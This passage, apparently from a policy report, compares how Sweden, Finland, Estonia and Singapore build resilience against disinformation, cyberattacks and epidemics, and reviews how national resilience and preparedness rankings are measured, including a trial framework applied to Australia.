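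A label can be a platform's notice that something is AI-made, or a signed record that software attaches to a file, showing its origin and later changes. The second kind, called content provenance, lets a newspaper prove that a photograph is its own, but it works only if every program that handles the file keeps the record. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. Someone who wants to deceive can also remove the record or use a model that never adds one.

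Labels also don't have quite the effect their designers intend. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI, some of them labelled as AI-written. Nearly everyone who saw the label believed it, but the labelled arguments were just as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. That is reasonable, since a good argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it. A fake confession, however, isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Yet when Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) warned people that a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing was a deepfake, the video still influenced many viewers' judgement of that person, including some who accepted that it was fake.

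Corrections do better at repairing factual beliefs. Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. On average, they made people's beliefs 0.59 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and most of the gain was still detectable more than two weeks later. However, studies of American voters have found that people may accept a correction about a candidate and still support the candidate. In an ordinary news feed, corrections also often don't reach the people who saw the falsehood.

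Removal is the only one of these measures that doesn't require readers to do anything. It is also the hardest to test, because an order applies to a whole country at once and leaves no comparison group. The closest thing to a trial was in January 2021, when Twitter closed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that less misinformation circulated afterward, even among users who had followed the banned accounts but stayed on the platform. The size of the effect is uncertain because other things changed that month, including the US presidency.

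### Do warnings make people distrust the truth?

One objection to these defenses is that people who are repeatedly warned about lies may stop believing anything, which would help attackers. Euronews' *How Sweden is fighting AI bots and Russian influence at the polls* (2026) cites an MPF poll in which 64 percent of Swedish adults thought foreign attempts to influence Sweden that year were likely. The figure could reflect healthy awareness or growing suspicion of everyone. Distinguishing between them requires studies that test belief in both true and false items.

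Several of these support the critic. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned Americans about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't help people spot fakes, but it made them more likely to dismiss real videos. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones.

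Whether such a warning helps on balance depends on how much of what people read is false. Suppose someone sees 100 news items, of which five are false (invented figures again). A warning cuts the share of false items she believes from 40 to 30 percent, and the share of true ones from 80 to 77 percent. On average, she then believes 0.5 fewer false items and almost three fewer true ones. If half the items were false, she would believe five fewer false items and 1.5 fewer true ones. Most people in Finland or Sweden read mainly ordinary journalism, so they are closer to the first case. But believing one false item can do more harm than disbelieving three true ones, for instance if the false one gives the wrong election date.

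Training can improve people's judgement without making them more suspicious of everything. Simchon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 prebunking experiments with about 37,000 participants, using a method that separates better judgement from general suspicion. They found a small improvement in judgement and no overall increase in suspicion. The question is probably not settled, because some of these researchers helped develop prebunking, and an earlier reanalysis of prebunking games by a different group found that the games mainly increased suspicion. The Bihar course also improved pupils' ability to tell true from false.

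The difference may be that a general warning such as "Beware of deepfakes" gives people a reason to doubt everything and no way to decide what to believe. Teaching them how to check a claim, or where the election authority publishes results, gives them a way to accept true information as well as reject false information. Governments should probably issue fewer general warnings and test how each new campaign affects belief in true information before they pay for it.

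### Sweden and Singapore compared

Sweden relies on detection, public explanation and requests to platforms, while Singapore's officials can order corrections, blocks and removals. No published evidence shows that either approach affects votes, but the two can be compared on speed and on how much they restrict free expression.

Singapore, whose orders carry heavy fines, is clearly faster when an official already knows about a post. Sweden had to persuade X that Holiday broke the platform's rules. It could also rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks such as coordinated disinformation, but X still took six days to remove videos that impersonated well-known newspapers. Sweden would lose little by having the power to demand quick removal in such cases, since nobody has a legitimate interest in impersonating a newspaper such as *Dagens Nyheter*.

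Orders are less useful against a network like Holiday, where most of the work lies in discovering that 1,200 accounts belong together. Many of the posts were opinions about real proposals, which a Swede could lawfully have written. What made them deceptive was the pretence of being 1,200 different people. The Swedish approach of targeting that behaviour avoids having an official decide which opinions are acceptable, and it removed the whole network where an order against individual posts would have left the accounts in place. (Singapore's foreign interference law can also restrict accounts.)

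Singapore's approach restricts free expression much more than Sweden's. Reporters Without Borders ranked Singapore 123rd in the world for press freedom in 2025 and Sweden fourth, though those rankings cover far more than election rules. Because Singapore allows an appeal only after compliance, opposition politicians have more to fear from an order than the foreign operator of a bot network, who can't be fined and will open new accounts. Sweden's approach risks letting a foreign campaign continue until after the vote.

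The fraud claims of September would have been difficult to handle under either system. A minister with Singapore's powers could have ordered corrections to posts that declared the whole election stolen. But whether that minister stayed in office might have depended on whether one county voted again, and prosecutors were still working out what had happened there. Leaving the decision to senior civil servants, as Singapore does during elections, reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't establish which allegations are true. *Borlänge kommun* (Gasslander, 2026) describes how a local broadcaster checked the claims instead. It obtained and read every report by the officials at the disputed polling station and found nothing that suggested widespread fraud. That took until 2 October, eleven days after the story broke, and most of the people abroad who had shared it have probably never heard of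 the reports.

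## Measuring resilience: a trial on Australia and a comparison of the four states

Researchers can't check a whole country's resilience directly, so they infer it by counting things that ought to accompany it, such as hospital beds or trained staff. A local broadcaster, by contrast, could check one claim about Borlänge by reading the reports from one polling station.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* applies this method to AI. Developers mostly judge how dangerous a model is by testing only the model. A company that also knew which countries had weak defences could set stricter safeguards there, and a government could use the same assessment to decide what to fix first. The framework sorts its indicators into three groups:

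- Vulnerability covers standing conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services or poor public health.
- Coping capacity is what a country can use straight after a shock, for example an emergency response team or a medical stockpile.
- Adaptive capacity covers slower work that improves the odds next time, like training security specialists or making DNA sellers screen their orders.

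To choose an indicator, researchers first decide which capacity would matter in an attack, then look for a number that approximates it. For example, a country needs cybersecurity specialists after a cyberattack, but few countries have counted theirs. One indicator suggested in the framework is the number of developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That figure is easy to get, but it includes game developers and leaves out network engineers who never share code.

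The groups also overlap. A shortage of hospital beds counts as vulnerability, although beds also help a hospital cope. The researchers considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded. This would have separated vulnerability from coping, but they decided that such harm would be too hard to measure.

### The Australian trial

The researchers tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected plenty of public data. Australia has no frontier lab and depends heavily on foreign technology. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. The table shows some of the researchers' findings.

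| | Cyber | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of firms with ten or more staff had cyber incidents (OECD average 19.5%); 97.1% of people are online | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6); 3.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births (OECD average 4.0) |
| Coping capacity | 1.8 million developers on GitHub; a national response centre open day and night | Index scores of 82.2% for disease surveillance and 61.1% for medical supply chains |
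| Adaptive capacity | 70% of firms reported taking preventive measures; 15% of government bodies met required practices | No compulsory screening of DNA orders; a national response plan from 2018 |

The researchers concluded from this that Australia could improve its medical supplies, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, its training for chemical and biological attacks, the security of its government offices and its cyber workforce. The advice is sensible, but Australian officials could probably have produced the same list without the framework.

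The gaps in the data are at least as informative as the results. The researchers found no cybersecurity index with useful detailed scores, so they filled the cyber column with scattered statistics. For chemical and biological risks, they relied on the Global Health Security Index in all three groups, so any flaw in that index affects the whole column. Evidence on training was thin and old, and included a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held chemical or biological training in the previous year. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to grade the 2018 response plan against NATO's standard, and it gave the plan a B minus. Such a grade is good enough for a prototype, but not for a health ministry's planning.

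Some of the numbers could be interpreted in opposite ways. The framework treats frequent cyber incidents as a sign of vulnerability, but part of Australia's 30.5 percent may reflect good detection.

The researchers did not calculate a total score, mainly because they had nothing to compare it with. They hadn't defined how much resilience would be enough, and they had no matching data from other countries. Many of their sources were also rankings. A country ranked fifth did better than most, but every country in the ranking may be unprepared.

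A total would also hide a decision about how capacities combine. Suppose one country scores 90 out of 100 for detecting outbreaks and 10 for treating patients, while another scores 50 for both. Their averages are equal. But if a country has to do both to save lives, multiplying the scores makes more sense than averaging them. The second country then scores almost three times as high (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09).

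### The rankings that governments cite

In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put 46 countries in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index. Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Singapore are all in that tier, so their placement gives no basis for choosing between their approaches. Australia is in it too, although only 15 percent of its government bodies met their required security practices that year. This is possible because the index scores countries mostly on their laws, agencies, strategies and agreements.

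The National Cyber Security Index, run by Estonia's e-Governance Academy, has a similar weakness. NCSI (2026) gives Sweden three out of three points for high-level leadership, based on a page on the Swedish government's website. This measure has some value, because a country with nobody in charge will probably handle a large attack badly. But a country can get all three points even if none of its agencies install software updates.

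A country's ranking also depends on which other countries are included. TekNorge's *Cybersikkerhet nordisk benchmark* compares Norway with Finland, Sweden and Denmark in six areas, partly by reusing other rankings. It scales its scores to the best Nordic result, so a country could rise because a neighbour got worse. The Media Literacy Index, which Finland leads, does not test people's media literacy.

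### Did health-security scores predict the pandemic?

COVID-19 let researchers test a ranking against a real epidemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, mainly using public documents. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both then had very many deaths, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had very few. Among the four states, Sweden ranked seventh, Finland tenth, Singapore 24th and Estonia 29th, but Sweden had by far the largest rise in deaths of the four in 2020.

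The first studies found no sign that higher scores helped countries against COVID-19. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had a heavier burden of the disease. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected it or how many people died. However, these studies used reported cases and deaths, which depend on how widely a country tests. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and to have many old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill.

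Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, then divided each country's figure by the number expected given the ages of its population. To use invented figures, suppose two countries of a million people each have 1,500 excess deaths, and the virus would normally kill 1 percent of people aged 65 or over and 0.01 percent of everyone younger. If 5 percent of people in the first country are 65 or over, it would be expected to have about 600 deaths. The second, with 20 percent in that age group, would be expected to have about 2,080. The older country did better than expected and the younger one much worse, although they had the same number of excess deaths.

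After these corrections and an adjustment for income, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths than expected. This finding held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, but not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had helped to produce the index.

A larger study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) had a different result. It covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, also adjusted for age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. These are associations between countries, so they can't establish that trust reduced infections.

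The index may therefore predict something, but too weakly for a difference of ten places to matter. A ministry would do better to use the index's detailed questions as a checklist. There seems to be no similar test of the cyber rankings, partly because no cyberattack has hit every country at once.

### Sweden's baseline

Sweden is trying to measure its own progress over time, which avoids some of the problems with rankings. The Swedish Ministry of Defence's *A New Era of Cybersecurity* (2025) sets 13 indicators for a strategy that runs to 2029.

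| Area | What should increase or improve |
|---|---|
| Systematic security work | Organisations using the national centre's advice; agencies measuring their own security; share of organisations with systematic protection |
| Knowledge and skills | Share of people who have learned from information campaigns; research projects with EU funding; cybersecurity companies; people trained; companies with a security certificate |
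| Handling incidents | Share of organisations with good procedures; simpler reporting; number of incidents reported; information sharing between agencies; feedback to those who report |

Most of these indicators measure activity. The government wants essential services to keep running through severe incidents, but none of the 13 indicators measures whether they do. The indicators also have no numerical targets, so training one more person than before would count as an improvement.

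Sweden counts a rise in reported incidents as a sign of progress, whereas the Australian trial counted a high rate of incidents as a sign of vulnerability. Both interpretations are reasonable. Sweden could distinguish better reporting from worse security by also publishing how long essential services were down, since a hospital outage is much harder to overlook than a stolen password.

The government adopted the strategy in March 2025. In October, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt genom det nationella cybersäkerhetscentret att genomföra mätning* (2025) ordered the National Cyber Security Centre to develop a method for measuring it and deliver the first results by 6 March 2026, within its existing budget. The centre does not appear to have published those results.

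*Fortsatt allvarliga brister i Sveriges cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026), a separate survey report by Myndigheten för civilt försvar, gives some idea of Sweden's starting point. Between April and September 2025, more than 300 public organisations assessed themselves in a four-part survey covering information security, IT, industrial control systems and digital suppliers. In every part, most organisations fell short of the level that indicates systematic work. Of the 47 that completed all four parts, only three reached that level in each one. Organisations that completed all four are probably more diligent than most, so the national results could be worse.

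Private companies run many of the essential services, but too few took part for the agency to analyse their answers. The agency wants the government to make participation in the next survey, in 2027, compulsory for companies under the cybersecurity law.

### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence on resilience varies a lot in quality. From weakest to strongest, it falls roughly into this order:

1. Plans and spending
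2. Surveys
3. Exercises
4. Performance in real incidents
5. Comparisons with a similar group that did not get the measure

Information on plans and spending is the easiest to find. Försvarsdepartementet's *Handlingsplan 2026* (2026) lists 91 cybersecurity activities, up from 72 the year before. TechSverige's *Reviewing the government's cyber billion* (2025) reports that Sweden's extra cybersecurity money would rise from SEK 300 million in 2026 to SEK 400 million in 2028, and questions how much it will achieve. The national centre gets part of this money, but even if the 290 municipalities and 21 regions shared the full 2026 amount, they would get an average of less than SEK 1 million each, roughly the cost of employing one specialist.

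Surveys measure what people believe about their own defences. According to SSF Stöldskyddsföreningen's *Små företags syn på cybersäkerhet* (2025), the small Swedish firms that had taken the fewest precautions were often the least worried, so they would describe themselves as secure if asked.

Exercises are better than self-assessments because participants have to act, although their value depends on whether the participants knew what was coming. The most useful ones bring in outsiders, because a tester who breaks in has found a real weakness, whatever the organisation wrote about itself. Testers imitating real attackers regularly try to break into Swedish financial institutions, and private companies are analysing the technical security of municipalities between 2025 and 2027.

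Real incidents show how people perform when mistakes have consequences, but only against the attack that happened. A comparison group, like the one in the Bihar trial of lessons on false claims, helps show what would have happened without the intervention. *From Compliance to Disclosure* (Boggini, 2026) uses a weaker comparison that is still useful for regulation. It compares the annual reports of 67 listed Dutch companies before and after two EU cybersecurity laws to find out whether the laws changed how companies work or only added paperwork. However, the threat also changed over those years, and a company can describe its security more fully without changing it.

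The order is a rule of thumb. A surprise test by skilled outsiders can be better evidence than a real attack by an amateur.

### The four states by threat

The table gives the strongest kind of public evidence for each state. A cell is empty if that evidence stops at plans and spending.

| Threat | Finland | Sweden | Estonia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Incident: freezer attacks, 2026 | Incidents: Miljödata, 2025; freezer attacks, 2026 | Incidents: attacks on websites, 2023–2025 | Incident: UNC3886, 2025–2026 |
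| Natural epidemic | Incident: COVID-19 | Incident: COVID-19 | Incident: COVID-19 | Incident: COVID-19 |
| Deliberate biological attack | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Deception | Survey: people judging true and false claims, 2024 | Incident: Holiday network, 2025–2026 | Empty | Incident: 95 accounts blocked, 2024 |

The labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the country's performance. Sweden has many cyber incidents to learn from, but few reflect well on the country. Nordic Defence Sector's *NCSC publishes annual report on cybersecurity work 2025* also lists the national grid operator and the public broadcaster among that year's targets.

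No cell reaches the top of the scale. Estonia's falling number of disruptive attacks on websites comes closest. Norway also had a low death toll in 2020, which weakens the case for crediting Finland's low toll to its stockpile. Nobody has published enough data to compare countries on the freezer attacks.

The empty row, for the deliberate release of a pathogen, is the most worrying for AI policy. Authorities may well have rehearsed for one, but outsiders can't judge how it went without published results. Investigators have publicly established that the attackers used AI in only one of the table's incidents, the Holiday network. The others are evidence about attacks that AI could make cheaper or more frequent.

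### What to copy first

Some of these measures cost very little per person. MPF, Sweden's psychological defence agency, had a budget of about SEK 156 million in 2025, or SEK 15 (less than €2) per resident. It asked for SEK 207 million for 2028, including SEK 30 million to develop AI tools. Finland's emergency stockpiling costs less than €5 per resident a year, excluding capital costs. These figures leave out what companies spend on their own preparations. A poorer country would pay lower wages, but it would buy software, medicine and foreign expertise at world prices, so the same agency could take a much larger share of its budget.

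Bangladesh is good evidence that a poor, large country can become much more resilient. A cyclone in 1970 killed as many as 500,000 people there. One in 2007 killed 4,234, according to Haque and colleagues (2012), who credit early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans and embankments, among other measures. Storms differ in where and when they reach land, so preparation doesn't explain the whole difference, but luck is unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall. Bangladesh did this with an average income far below any Nordic state's and without a system of total defence.

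The cyber equivalent of an early warning is a small team that searches for exposed equipment and tells the owners. One office can do this for a whole country, as the Finnish and Norwegian centres did after the French freezer attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar approach to phishing in 2016, when it began getting hosting companies to take down fake websites. *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On* (2018), the centre's own review, reports that Britain's share of the world's known phishing sites fell from above 5 percent in mid-2016 to about 3 percent in late 2017. Because this is a share of the world total, a general decline in phishing is less likely to explain the fall. Some of the criminals probably just moved their sites abroad, which helps British hosting companies but does much less for people receiving the emails.

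After that, a poor state could keep offline copies of its most important registers and decide who would lead the response if each essential service failed. Large physical stockpiles should probably come later because they tie up money for years, and in a state with weak auditing, stored grain may go missing before it is needed.

Coordination is often the obstacle for a large country. Jones and Maher list divisions between levels of government and public scepticism among the difficulties of bringing total defence to Australia. But a federation can start with two or three states and compare them with the rest, which Singapore can't do. It also doesn't have to adopt one country's whole model. Huskaj and Axelsson's *No Universal Blueprint* compares eight European cyber strategies and points out that even close neighbours can differ considerably in how they govern cybersecurity.

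A state whose citizens distrust it should begin with measures that work whether or not anyone believes the government. In a 2018 Gallup survey, only 9 percent of Ukrainians had confidence in their government, the lowest share in the world. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours, which didn't require customers to trust anyone. This worked because the old manual equipment was still there and people knew how to use it, so a country that modernises its grid should think carefully before removing that equipment.

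Other parts of the four models depend on things that are hard to import:

- Finland and Singapore rely on conscription for their reservists. Sweden's civil duty works only because the state knows who lives in the country and can require them to serve.
- Estonia's digital services need reliable registers and officials who keep them accurate. Singapore's compulsory audits need auditors whom companies can't bribe or ignore.
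- Estonia bought its vaccines through the EU. A country without such partners would have to negotiate alone or wait.

Outside help can sometimes replace an alliance. In February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that the government could store data in commercial clouds. It then moved important records to data centres abroad, as Estonia had done with its data embassy, but in a hurry. Foreign companies provided much of the service free, which a country in a less prominent war could not count on.

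### When success leaves no record

Defenders of resilience spending usually argue that its greatest successes are invisible, because an attacker who looks at a well-protected power company and gives up does not announce the decision. Total defence relies on this kind of deterrence. As Jones and Maher describe the Finnish version, a society that can clearly hold out for a long time makes an attack look not worth starting. Counting attacks would then leave out the ones that the best-prepared country prevented.

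*Har aldri nådd makspuls* (Urke, 2026) describes a Norwegian scale for the national cyber situation, on which level five means a national crisis. Norway has never reached level five, which may be because its defences are good or because nobody has seriously tried to attack it. The scale doesn't show which.

An agency can defend its spending on preparation whatever happens, by taking a quiet year as proof that the preparation works and a bad year as proof that the country needs more of it. Bangladesh doesn't have this problem with cyclones, because a cyclone's strength is on record even if nobody dies. Defenders against deliberate attacks need a similar measure of an attack's strength that doesn't depend on the harm it causes.

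Decoy computers can help measure how often attackers try to break in. A decoy might look like a water company's control system but control nothing, so anyone who tries to log in is almost certainly an attacker. Suppose Norland and Sudland each have five serious break-ins a year at real water companies, and identical decoys suggest that attackers made about 1,000 attempts on Norland's companies and 100 on Sudland's. Norland then stopped 99.5 percent of attempts and Sudland 95 percent, so Sudland's failure rate was ten times as high even though both had the same number of break-ins. The method works best for attackers who scan the whole internet, and it misses a spy who targets a single ministry.

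Deterrence should also produce evidence. If a country announces a new defence and attempts fall there but not in similar neighbouring countries, the announcement probably had some effect. If attempts rise in those neighbours at the same time, the attackers have probably moved. Servers seized by police and leaked records, such as the thousands of internal messages leaked from the ransomware group Conti in 2022, could show which targets criminals considered and why they dropped them. However, these records don't cover groups that nobody has caught.

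The best test would randomly choose which municipalities have their security analysed first, since Sweden can't analyse them all at once. A year later, researchers could compare them with the municipalities still waiting. If 10 percent of municipalities normally have a serious incident in a year, and the analysis halves that, researchers would need about 430 municipalities in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sweden has only 290, but Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark together have about 1,050, which would be enough.
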